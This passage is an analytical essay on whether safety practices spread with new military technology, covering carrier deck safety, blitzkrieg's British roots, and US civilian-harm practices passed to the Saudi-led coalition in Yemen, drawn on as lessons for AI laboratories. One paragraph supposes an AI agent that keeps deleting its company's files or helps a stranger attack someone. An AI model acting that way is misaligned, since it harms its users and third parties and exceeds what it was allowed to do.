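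The third invention was the steam catapult, which could launch heavier aircraft than the hydraulic kind. Britain sent the trial ship HMS Perseus across the Atlantic in early 1952 to demonstrate it, and the US Navy decided to adopt it that year. In May 1954, before the first American steam catapult was in regular use, hydraulic fluid from an older catapult exploded aboard USS Bennington and killed 103 men. The disaster made the navy's planned switch to steam more urgent.

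The Americans successfully adopted all three inventions within a few years, and in one case overtook the inventors. But safety was only part of the appeal, because carriers also needed these devices to make full use of heavy jets. A practice that saved lives but reduced performance, such as the British petrol stowage, spread much less easily.

### Equipment, procedures and aircraft

US Navy figures give an idea of the effect. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people in flying accidents. Carrier landing accidents fell from 35 per 10,000 landings in 1954 to 7 in 1957, a drop of 80%. Chance can't explain a change of that size because landings are so frequent. A fleet making 100,000 landings a year would have gone from 350 accidents to 70.

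The timing suggests that the new decks and sights caused much of this change, since the US Navy was fitting them to its carriers in those years. But pilots were also getting used to jets, and the navy was retiring some very dangerous ones, such as the F7U Cutlass, more than a quarter of which were lost in accidents. Without a comparison of the same aircraft and similarly trained pilots on old and new decks, nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

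Standard procedures came too late to explain the fall. Until 1961, American squadrons flying the same aircraft often followed different procedures. That year the navy introduced NATOPS, a programme that gave each type of aircraft one manual, checked pilots against it and let crews propose changes. The rate of major accidents in all naval flying, on land and at sea, had already fallen from over 50 per 100,000 hours in the early 1950s to around 20 by 1961. It dropped below 10 over the next two decades. NATOPS probably contributed to the later drop, but from the late 1950s the navy had also trained pilots on a specific type of aircraft before sending them to a squadron, and had reorganised its maintenance.

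British experience shows how much the aircraft mattered. The Royal Navy had invented the safer deck, the sight and the catapult, but still lost 39 of its 76 Scimitar jets, mostly in accidents. The Scimitar was heavy and fast for the small British carriers it flew from. An organisation that invents the best safety equipment can lose much of the benefit by using it for something more dangerous.

### The carrier as a school

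By the 1980s, American carriers seemed so safe, given how dangerous their crews' work was, that they became a standard example in the study of accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two carriers through training and across the Pacific, and reported on them in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Their work helped found research on "high-reliability organisations", which do hazardous work with very few serious failures.

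Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could stop all flying on seeing a danger, and had a duty to do so. The researchers had expected a rigid hierarchy. Sailors were not punished for stopping flights by mistake, and often received public praise when they were right. The politics of blame that Sagan describes was largely absent from the flight deck.

Crews also checked one another constantly. For each landing, sailors had to set four engines, which controlled the wires, to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. A wrong setting could tear off the hook or let the aircraft roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people listened to the exchange about the settings and reacted when something sounded wrong. Aircraft had landed on USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced crew members thought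 the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

Very little of this was in a manual. Rochlin and colleagues call NATOPS and similar guidelines a "book of historical errors". They tell crews what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship work. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so, and the ship was "one gigantic school" where new members learned from long-serving petty officers who moved from ship to ship. When one carrier's preparation was cut by just two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

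*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that this research recommends to others, including backup systems, authority for the people closest to a danger, a strong safety culture, continuous training and learning from near misses. Sagan doubts that they work as well elsewhere. In *The Limits of Safety*, he used the record of American nuclear weapons to test this optimistic theory against Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave no time to recover. The nuclear forces also had backup systems, strict discipline and a strong culture, but their record was full of near-accidents. Sagan thinks some of these features made matters worse, because extra safety devices can add new ways to fail and a proud organisation may hide its mistakes to protect its reputation.

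Carriers may also be a weaker example than they seem. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather with little consequence. They add that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. Rochlin and colleagues gave no overall accident rate, so a very low error rate in setting the wires does not prove that the whole ship was safe. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, notes that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many tasks and may not be representative of the rest.

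The argument about peacetime is strong, but Dulac and colleagues support it badly. They cite the grounding of the Enterprise to show what combat stress can do, although the ship hit the rock during an exercise off San Diego. A fire during the Vietnam War is better evidence. In July 1967 a rocket went off by itself on the crowded deck of USS Forrestal and struck a parked aircraft. Fuel caught fire, bombs exploded, and 134 men died. Investigators found that the crew had been breaking the rules by connecting the rockets' firing cables too early, so that aircraft could launch faster. By then the US Navy had been running carriers for 45 years, and NATOPS was six years old. After the fire, the navy gave its sailors much better firefighting training.

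### What adopters can copy and what they learn by losing

Rochlin and colleagues ended by predicting how the Soviet Union would fare with its first large carrier, which was then being fitted out. They expected its crew to need several training cycles of two or three years each to come close to Western performance, and some to die while learning unless the Soviets were "remarkably lucky". Soviet engineers could see the angled deck in photographs of American carriers, but not how a dozen sailors listened for a wrong number.

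The ship, now called Admiral Kuznetsov, went on its first combat deployment in 2016, about a quarter of a century after entering service. It lost two jets off Syria within three weeks, after trouble with the wires that stop landing aircraft. Poor maintenance and too little flying probably contributed, so the losses don't prove that lack of experience was the cause. But they fit a wider pattern described in Strategic Studies Quarterly, in which carriers spread further after 1945 than the practice of carrier warfare did.

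Waltz was therefore partly right. Navies that lost ships and pilots became more careful, even when they had little concern for safety in general. They copied equipment quickly if it also improved performance and they were in close contact with the inventor. But they usually improved procedures, and protection that reduced performance, only after a disaster of their own. Taiho, for example, exploded two years after Lexington for much the same reason.

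To learn from losses, an organisation must also suffer them itself, suffer them often, and recognise their cause. Carrier landings met all three conditions. A company whose AI agent keeps deleting the company's files is in a similar position, and will probably fix the problem whether or not the developer helps. If the model helps a stranger attack somebody else, the company may never find out. Nor can the company learn from a disaster that happens once in fifty years in time to prevent it.

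## Armoured warfare and the intentions of its inventors

Navies had a selfish reason to make their carriers safer, but a new way of attacking mostly harms other people. Any restraint in its use has to come from another source, perhaps its inventors' aims. Tank warfare is a useful test of this because its early British theorists hoped to win wars with less killing, and German officers read the ideas they published.

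The German version became known as blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". Tanks, motorised infantry, artillery and aircraft attack together, and their commanders coordinate by radio. They break through the enemy's line at a weak point and drive far behind it, cutting off supplies and headquarters faster than the enemy can respond. The attackers can then surround the troops still holding the front.

### A name that came after the victory

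Karl-Heinz Frieser (2022) argues in *Blitzkrieg-Legende* that Germany had no settled doctrine of "blitzkrieg" when it defeated France in 1940, although the word suggests one. German leaders expected the fighting to last for years, as in the First World War, and planned the economy accordingly. The historian Adam Tooze told Laurence Rees in *Germany's new form of war* that Hitler's priority in December 1939 was to triple ammunition production, not to build more tanks. No German army manual had "blitzkrieg" in its title. Researchers have found the word in only two German military articles from the 1930s, and neither described a new kind of tank warfare.

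*Victory in the West 1940*, an opinionated essay in Quarterly Review, objects that the tank general Heinz Guderian had set out much of the method in his 1937 book *Achtung – Panzer!*, and that Germany deliberately put radios in its tanks. *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, HistoryNet's largely admiring review of Frieser's book, also remarks that the campaign he describes sounds rather like blitzkrieg.

Both objections are fair, but neither refutes Frieser's main point. The German army had trained its armoured divisions for fast attack well before 1940 without agreeing on how to win a whole war with them. Markus Pöhlmann writes in *Hitler’s Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces* that using these divisions as spearheads had become integral to German doctrine by the end of the French campaign.

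### British ideas and British trials

Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916 to help infantry cross trenches and barbed wire, but they achieved little. A massed tank attack at Cambrai in November 1917 showed what tanks could do, although the British missed their main objective. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the Tank Corps, helped plan the attack.

In the spring of 1918 Fuller proposed what became known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks and aircraft would first attack the German headquarters, so that nobody could direct the defence. Heavy tanks, infantry and artillery would then break through the front, and cavalry, light tanks and infantry in lorries would pursue the retreating Germans. Fuller wanted bombers to hit supply and road centres but to spare the signal lines, so that bad news would spread panic. He later compared ordinary battle to a series of slight wounds from which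 a man slowly bleeds to death, and his own method to "a shot through the brain". The plan depended on a tank that the British army did not yet have, and the war ended before anyone could try it.

In May 1927 the British army formed the Experimental Mechanised Force, a brigade and the world's first armoured formation of its kind. For two years it exercised against ordinary infantry and cavalry, and the Royal Air Force showed how aircraft could support it. The force was controversial within the army, which disbanded it in February 1929. British manuals of the time taught that tanks, infantry and artillery should fight together, but they stressed detailed planning and rigid control and warned against pursuing a success too boldly. This left little room for the kind of advance Fuller had imagined.

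### What Germany added

The peace treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to build or import tanks. Pöhlmann thinks the ban made German officers more interested in a weapon they had been slow to take up during the war. They used dummy tanks on manoeuvres and secretly tested prototypes in the Soviet Union, but they learned most from foreign publications, including Fuller's. By 1928 they were working these lessons into German doctrine.

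The German army's main organisational step was the panzer division, which it debated from 1929 and formally established in October 1935. Most other armies had experience only with armoured brigades. A panzer division had nearly 12,000 men and combined a tank brigade with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and reconnaissance troops, so the tanks did not have to wait for men on foot. The division also needed an air force able and willing to attack targets close to the advancing tanks. Pöhlmann calls this an essential condition of success.

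Germany also used radio more widely than its opponents. Clark (1998), in a thesis on military radio between the wars, found that the German army distributed sets to the lowest practical level. The British had thought about mobile warfare but went to France in 1939 with a communications system designed for infantry. According to HistoryNet, Germany had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as France. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had no radio at his headquarters, according to another HistoryNet article.

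Fast communication was especially useful to an army whose officers could act without asking permission. Under the German system of delegated command, or *Auftragstaktik*, a superior set the aim and left the method to the officer on the spot. The practice went back at least to the nineteenth century, so Germany did not need to import it. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French ones rarely took less than two or three days. French orders could also be confused. *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015) gives the example of General Jean Flavigny, who was supposed to both form a defensive line against the German tanks at Sedan and attack them as soon as possible.

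Delegation made German commanders quicker but also harder to control. Erwin Rommel, for instance, switched off his radios during one night advance so that his superiors could not call him back.

Tank numbers for May 1940 help show how much this organisation mattered. The history blog *WWII Myths* (2013) compares Frieser's count of Allied tanks with a count of German tanks from another book.

| Force | Tanks, May 1940 |
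|---|---|
| French, on the north-eastern front | 3,254 |
| British, in France | 310 |
| British, on the way to France | 330 |
| Belgian | about 270 |
| Dutch armoured vehicles | 40 |
| **Allied total** | **4,204** |
| **German total, including 154 command tanks** | **2,582** |

The Allies had about 1.6 times as many tanks as Germany, or 1.5 times without those still on their way. More than half of the German tanks were also light models, armed with machine guns or a 20-millimetre gun that could do little against heavier tanks. An older count by Doughty gives 2,431 French tanks and 2,439 German ones, excluding command vehicles, so even on that count Germany had no useful advantage in numbers. Doughty attributes much of the difference in results to Germany massing its ten armoured divisions while France scattered its own.

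Tank counts cannot show that organisation was the only cause, because they leave out aircraft and luck. Frieser emphasises chance, and HistoryNet's reviewer thinks even a decent Allied performance should have stopped the German thrust through the Ardennes forest. But the counts rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that Germany won because it had more tanks, and they fit Krepinevich's argument that the advantage goes to whoever first uses an invention well.

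### How much Germany owed to Britain

After the war the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart claimed much of the credit for the German method and asked Guderian to acknowledge him in his memoirs. In a letter quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he suggested that Guderian "might care to insert a remark" explaining that Liddell Hart had recommended long-range attacks on an enemy's communications and a division combining tanks with infantry, and that these ideas had particularly impressed Guderian. Guderian added a tribute to the English edition that is missing from the German one.

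The political scientist John Mearsheimer later documented how persistently Liddell Hart drew such praise from German generals, exaggerated it and spread it. Guderian's memoir is also poor evidence of other people's roles, because it inflates his own. HistoryNet's *Guderian* describes how the memoir helped make him a legend, and Pöhlmann points out that he had an able staff and depended on the support of his superior, Oswald Lutz.

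Other historians have defended part of the claim. According to the online discussion *Basil Liddel Hart*, Brian Bond accepts that Liddell Hart influenced the Germans, but only through his work of the 1920s, and gives Fuller similar credit. Azar Gat, using German sources that earlier historians had not examined, rejects some of the serious charges against Liddell Hart. He concludes that British theory and practice decisively influenced the officers who created the panzer divisions.

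Documents from the time support Gat better than any memoir could, because nobody then had a wartime reputation to protect. In 1924, for example, the German tank specialist Ernst Volckheim published a booklet discussing a British major's treatise on how to organise and use tanks.

The ideas had other sources. The historian Robert Citino told Rees that the Germans were trying to "restore a very old way of war", based on movement. Soviet officers developed a similar theory, called deep battle, from their war against Poland in 1919–1920. A resemblance between German practice and British writing is therefore weak evidence of copying.

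Mearsheimer and Gat can both be largely right, since Liddell Hart could have exaggerated his own influence even if Britain's influence on the German army was considerable. The German army seems to have taken ideas about armoured formations and deep attack partly from Britain and combined them with its own tradition of command. It learned of the British ideas mostly by reading, whereas the Japanese navy had British instructors to teach its first carrier pilots.

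### A method meant to spare lives

Fuller and Liddell Hart had both served in the First World War, in which armies spent years trying to wear each other down. Both hoped that an army whose command had broken down would give up before it had to be destroyed. This hope partly came true in France in 1940. Germany took six weeks to defeat opponents it had failed to beat in four years of the earlier war, and HistoryNet's reviewer calls the victory "comparatively bloodless". Tens of thousands of soldiers died, but far fewer than on the same front in 1914–1918.

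The hope mainly concerned soldiers, however, and many of the road centres that Fuller wanted to bomb were towns. Fuller also became a fascist, so he shared some values with the people who took up his work.

A quick victory can also be followed by mass killing. Germany defeated Poland in about five weeks in 1939, then occupied it and murdered millions of its civilians. Pöhlmann writes that the Nazi "war of conquest and annihilation" can't be imagined without Guderian's tank force. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the German high command issued orders that practically suspended international law there. The orders meant death for captured political officers, supposed partisans (often a code word for Jews) and prisoners of war. Guderian, like most German generals, followed these orders and passed them on.

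That September his tanks helped to surround the Soviet armies around Kiev. Encirclement leaves many defenders alive, much as the theorists had hoped, but as prisoners whose survival depends on their captors. Germany captured about three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and more than half of them had died by the following spring. Most of the French and British soldiers captured in 1940 survived the war. German policy towards the two enemies can explain this difference, but the method of attack can't, because it was much the same in both campaigns.

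### What there was to pass on

Fuller and Liddell Hart had published a hope that paralysing an army would save lives, which is much less than a safety practice. Nobody had tested whether it did, and Plan 1919 contained no list of places to spare and no procedure for handling prisoners. A German officer could follow the whole method, unaltered, without sharing the hope behind it. The method also served the country Germany had invaded when the Red Army learned from German armoured doctrine and used what it had learned to drive the Germans out.

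The rules protecting prisoners came from international law, including the 1929 Geneva Convention, which Germany had ratified. German officers knew these rules and mostly applied them to British and French prisoners, but in 1941 their leaders chose to set them aside. Ding's theory is that safeguards fail to spread because engineers lack the contact to explain them. It does little to account for this choice, since more meetings between British and German tank officers would hardly have changed it.

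Britain never carried out Plan 1919, so it is also impossible to say whether the inventors would have kept to their own aims. A fair test of whether adopters keep a practice needs an originator that followed it, as the Royal Navy did with its petrol stowage.

The case is therefore relevant to only a small part of what AI laboratories do, mainly their published research. It has little bearing on capability tests, trained refusals or monitoring, which are working practices that an adopter can keep or drop. A laboratory may describe a new training method in a paper and say that it hopes the method will benefit everyone, but a reader needs only the description to use it.

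## Precision-guided weapons and the protection of civilians

Fuller only hoped that his method would spare lives, whereas the American armed forces spent decades developing practices to protect civilians from their guided bombs. These include lists of places not to hit, methods for predicting harm to bystanders, and investigations of strikes that went wrong. The practices mainly benefit people outside the armed forces that use them, so an adopter gains little by copying them. The United States sold guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and supplied training and advice, so the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen is a good test of whether such practices spread with the weapons.

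### From Vietnam to the standard bomb

To guide a laser-guided bomb, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflection, and small fins steer the bomb towards it. Cloud, smoke or dust can block the light. A satellite-guided bomb instead carries the target's coordinates and works out its own position from satellite signals and motion sensors. It can be used in any weather, but if the coordinates are wrong, it will hit the wrong place.

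American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968, and in 1972 used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of sorties with ordinary bombs. Wide use took much longer, which Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, attributes to long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of what American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, but about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then the United States had a cheap kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one.

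A pilot with a guided bomb can destroy one building and leave its neighbour standing, but people still have to choose the right building. In May 1999 American satellite-guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs landed where the planners had sent them, but the planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to keep embassies from being targeted still had its old address.

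### Lists, estimates and lawyers

A no-strike list records places that forces should not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American forces, makes each regional commander responsible for a list. Intelligence agencies supply the locations. The lists need constant updating, as the Belgrade case shows.

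Collateral damage estimation predicts the harm an attack will do to civilians and their property. The instruction reduces it to five questions. Have we positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method spare them and still achieve the aim? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that number excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and should a more senior commander decide?

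A trained analyst answers the second, third and fourth questions by working through up to five levels. At each level, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using distances from tables based on weapon tests, combat experience and computer models. If the area contains nothing that needs protection, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, they move to the next level, which usually shrinks the area by restricting how the pilot may attack.

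| Level | What the analyst considers | When the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | The target and its surroundings, with a wide hazard area | An unprotected person outside the target has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound |
| 2. General analysis | The use of precision-guided weapons | As above |
| 3. Weaponeering | A particular weapon and fuse | As above |
| 4. Refined analysis | Ways to contain the blast, such as a fuse that delays it until the bomb is inside the target or underground | The blast would do less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings |
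| 5. Casualty analysis | How many people are likely to be nearby by day and by night | Expected casualties do not exceed the limit set for the operation |

The hazard distances allow for two sources of error. A bomb may miss its aiming point, and the aiming point may be in the wrong place. The instruction combines them as follows:

**total error = √(weapon error² + target location error²)**

Each error is the radius within which 90% of cases fall. If the weapon error were 5 metres and the location error 12 metres (invented figures), the total would be 13 metres. A bomb that always hit its aiming point would reduce the total only to 12 metres. Once bombs are accurate, most further improvement has to come from better intelligence about where targets are.

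Even a careful estimate doesn't cover weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions, or people who walk or drive past. According to a footnote in the instruction, most incidents result from attacking something that was misidentified. When a target appears suddenly, a pilot or a controller on the ground may make a quick estimate without the usual tools, which the instruction calls a degraded method. The estimate is also only advice, and commanders should not treat it as sufficient reason to hold back from attacking a lawful target.

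Military lawyers advise on whether a planned attack meets the law of war, which forbids attacks that target civilians or are expected to harm them excessively. After an attack, commanders assess reports of civilian casualties and may order an investigation, pay compensation or change procedures. This work depends on people who know the local list, understand the tables and can delay an attack. Of the AI practices discussed earlier, it most resembles testing for dangerous capabilities, which an organisation can't learn to do just by reading the rules.

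### What the coalition in Yemen received

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had taken Yemen's capital. The United States sent about two dozen military personnel to Riyadh to advise on intelligence and targeting, but preventing civilian casualties was not part of their job. As reports of bombed hospitals and schools mounted, the Pentagon sent lawyers and targeting specialists to teach short courses.

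In October 2015 the State Department sent Larry Lewis, an analyst who had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, to the coalition. In *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, Lewis (2019) recounts that the coalition was receptive and brought its rules of engagement closer to American practice. From the end of 2015 until a ceasefire in April 2016, it carried out moderately fewer strikes of the kinds that had caused concern.

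The gains did not last, because they had depended on particular officers who moved to other posts during the ceasefire. Within weeks of the fighting resuming in August 2016, the coalition bombed a hospital, a school and a potato crisp factory. In October it hit a funeral hall and killed about 150 people. Its own investigators had already identified in earlier incidents the faults that led to that strike.

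Several parts of the American system existed in Riyadh in some form, but often without the part that would have made them work.

| Practice | What the coalition took up | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | A list for use in planning | Pilots couldn't see it in the cockpit and did not have to radio headquarters to check it |
| Collateral damage estimation | Quick estimates by pilots and people on the ground | Trained air controllers; American training and software came under agreements that took effect only in 2019 and 2020 |
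| Investigation | A joint team, set up in 2016 with American and British help | A regular way to turn its recommendations into new procedures |
| Training | Courses and seminars on law and targeting | Enough attention to improvised strikes, which did most of the harm |

Most modern strike aircraft, including Saudi Arabia's, lack a cockpit display of protected sites. American forces compensate with highly trained controllers who direct aircraft from the ground. In Yemen, Lewis writes, this work fell to "a pickup team of the willing". Some were so eager for a strike that pilots attacked a vehicle in a crowded street when they could have waited ten minutes for it to leave town.

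The United States had therefore passed on the more visible parts of its practice much more successfully than the skilled work behind them, as Ding's theory would predict. The few months of improvement came when advisers studied the coalition's own mistakes and worked with the people responsible. Lewis found no such improvement from general courses or friendly relations.

### Counting the casualties

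Lewis used records from ACLED, which collects reports of violent events, to see whether the campaign became safer. The last column below combines Lewis's two measures: how often an operation harmed civilians, and how many people it killed or wounded when it did.

| Year | Coalition operations | Share that harmed civilians | Casualties in each harmful operation | Casualties per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
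| 2016 | 4,980 | 8.2% | 8.2 | 67 |
| 2017 | 4,458 | 8.4% | 5.7 | 48 |
| 2018 | 3,838 | 14.6% | 4.6 | 67 |

Between 2016 and 2018, strikes became much more likely to harm civilians, but each harmful strike hurt fewer people on average. The two changes cancelled out, so an average operation was as dangerous to civilians in 2018 as in 2016. Total casualties fell from 3,355 to 2,588 entirely because there were fewer operations.

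These figures rely on public reports, which may have become more complete over time. When a report mentioned wounded people without giving a number, Lewis counted one, so the totals are too low. The records begin in 2016, so they don't cover the period before the advice started, and the 2016 figure combines the better months with the relapse. The evidence for the temporary improvement comes from separate tracking at the State Department and depends largely on the judgement of the adviser whose work it supports.

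Totals for the whole war vary too. *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a United Nations estimate that about 23,000 coalition airstrikes killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians from March 2015 to August 2021. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren puts civilian deaths from coalition strikes at nearly 15,000. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if deaths made up 57% of the UN total, as they did of casualties in the ACLED records, roughly 10,000 civilians were killed. The letter covers a somewhat longer period, but its figure may include people who were wounded.

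American officials also disagreed about whether the coalition had improved. US Air Force advisers reported "clear and substantial progress" between October 2017 and February 2019, a period that includes the year when the share of harmful operations rose sharply. The advisers had seen Saudi officers prepare strikes more patiently, but they had no access to the cell that ran improvised strikes. Their observations may have been accurate, but the casualty records are better evidence of whether the practice protected anyone.

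### The coalition's own account

The coalition's investigators, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, had completed 233 investigations by December 2021. GAO gives more detail for an earlier group of 219, of which the team had described 48 at press briefings. The team held the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight cases and for damage to civilian property in four. It recommended compensation in these cases and, in two of them, legal accountability for officers who broke targeting procedures.

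In August 2018 the coalition bombed a school bus in a market and killed more than 40 children. It later admitted mistakes in following its rules of engagement, but maintained that the bus was a legitimate target. UN investigators were troubled by how often the team blamed "technical error" without any visible change in procedure afterwards.

The team's work was better than its public statements suggested. On a visit in September 2016, Lewis found its internal reports more detailed and self-critical than the press releases, which other Saudi officials had rewritten. After the coalition bombed a humanitarian organisation's convoy, one release blamed the organisation for failing to coordinate the convoy with the coalition.

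Coordination with the coalition did not always protect civilian sites. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Civilian harm in the war in Yemen* describes a June 2018 strike on a cholera treatment centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity said it had given the coalition the centre's location a dozen times. The roof was also clearly marked.

### Conditions on the sale of weapons

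A seller can try to make a buyer careful by attaching conditions to the sale. American law allows governments to use American weapons for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. According to Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S.-Made Weapons in Yemen*, the State Department must report promptly to Congress when it learns of unauthorised use.

The United States had a great deal of leverage over Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. GAO counted at least $54.6 billion in American military support for the two countries from 2015 to 2021, nearly all of it sales. But the Pentagon had reported no cases of possible misuse against civilians in Yemen, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. Associated Press' *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022) adds that the State Department objected and supplied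 records of its oversight, but the auditors did not change their conclusion.

The failure was partly due to design. Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials had no specific guidance for reporting or investigating it. The monitoring programme sent inspectors to count missiles and check storeroom locks, but did not track where buyers dropped bombs. When officials in Saudi Arabia prepared new sales, they generally did not consider how the country had used earlier weapons. They also pointed out that buyers are sovereign states and can refuse to share information about how they use weapons.

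American agencies did investigate when they suspected that equipment had reached the wrong hands, as with claims that the Emirates had passed armoured vehicles to partners in Yemen and that Saudi Arabia had lost control of two anti-tank missiles. The United States enforced the conditions that protected its own technology much more seriously than those that protected Yemeni civilians. Sellers, like buyers, seem to take more care to protect themselves than to protect others.

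Attempts to use arms sales as pressure were short-lived. After the funeral bombing, the Obama administration held back several weapons packages, but the Trump administration released guided bombs in 2017. The State Department had ended most of its advice on reducing civilian harm, partly because it feared complicity. When the coalition asked for more help in February 2017, the department made it wait until Saudi Arabia could show progress. For a time, Saudi Arabia could get American bombs more easily than advice on avoiding civilian deaths. Lewis recommends cutting weapons and operational support while increasing the advice.

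In 2018 Congress required the State Department to certify three times whether the two governments were acting to reduce harm to civilians. Without these certifications, the United States would have to stop refuelling most coalition aircraft on missions in Yemen. The first certification relied on a memorandum that said both governments followed the agreements on American weapons "with rare exception" but did not describe the exceptions. The refuelling ended by mutual agreement that November, and the department never submitted the other two certifications, although GAO concluded that it was still required to.

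In November 2019 the Pentagon adopted a more practical condition. Buyers of certain munitions must now also be able to estimate collateral damage, and those without an adequate system of their own must take the American software, data and training. In *U.S. Works With Allies, Partners to Minimize Civilian Casualties*, Garamone's article for the Pentagon's news service, officials described the United States as the only arms exporter with policies to reduce the danger to civilians. The rule provides a way to pass on the safety practice as well as the weapons, but it can't make buyers use the software or act on its estimates.

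### Allies with a shared method, and Russia

American allies have had closer and longer contact with these procedures. American commands may release the 2015 instruction to foreign governments that are planning or fighting alongside them. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the Pentagon also prepared a targeting manual for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

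The results are visible in allied doctrine. France's joint doctrine centre published its own method for estimating collateral damage, which CICDE (2014) presents as an aid to decisions, not a restriction. The alliance's targeting doctrine, NATO (2016), calls for particular care near places on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to the paragraph on this care because it derives the duty to limit collateral damage from a different legal principle.

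The allies may have produced similar documents without copying America. France, for instance, had its own reason to develop a method, because it is bound by a 1977 treaty that requires precautions in attack and that the United States never ratified. But allies fly in the same operations, where a common method is useful to everyone. A coalition headquarters may refuse permission to strike if a pilot can't explain the risk to civilians. In Yemen, there was no American-run headquarters that could refuse permission.

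Russia built its own guided bombs and satellite navigation system, and had no comparable exchange with American targeting staff. When it began bombing in Syria in September 2015, it mostly dropped unguided bombs. The United Nations gave Russia the locations of hospitals and other humanitarian sites so that Russian aircraft could avoid them. Attacks on such sites continued. In 2020 a UN inquiry, which did not name Russia, reported that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out several of them.

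Even without American software or training, Russia had the information that a no-strike list would contain. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence that a lack of contact was the problem. Better methods of estimating blast damage would have made little difference if commanders did not intend to spare the hospitals.

### The Pentagon's own retreat

American practice has also changed. The fifth level of the estimate used to include a numerical limit on expected casualties, which commanders set for each operation. If an attack would probably exceed the limit, someone more senior had to decide. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed this number from its doctrine in 2018. The Pentagon considered its estimation process rigorous without it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without such a number nothing forces commanders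 to discuss how much harm is acceptable.

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had watched a car for hours and mistaken its driver for a terrorist. A year later the Pentagon announced its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, which called for more analysis before attacks, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. This analysis addressed misidentification more directly than better blast calculations could. Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* that by December 2023 the plan had become a standing instruction to the whole department.

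The programme lasted only briefly after the administration that created it left office. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). This was months before the war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes how the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

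The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. That is plausible, but the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes the United States carried out and where, so we can't tell from the total how many lives the programme would have saved.

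By August 2026, criticism had made a partial restoration possible. The following month, a group of countries that works on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters. The United States had helped to found the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). Its allies were continuing a practice that the United States had started and then largely dropped.

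### Whether war aims explain the difference

One objection is that armed forces protect civilians when doing so serves their aims. On this view, Saudi Arabia and Russia fought differently from NATO because they had different aims, and advice would not have changed how they fought. The American retreat supports this objection, because the Pentagon had the knowledge, staff and written rules, and its leaders chose to do without much of them.

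The Yemen evidence is more mixed. With help from the coalition's investigators, Lewis reconstructed incidents from 2015 and 2016 and mostly found operational failings, some of which may still have broken the law. Most of the harm came from improvised attacks, where pilots knew least about what was below them. If the coalition had mainly wanted to hit civilians, planned attacks would probably have done much of the damage, because planners have time to choose their targets. The coalition's aims also did not obviously change in early 2016, when its conduct improved, or that August, when its conduct got worse again.

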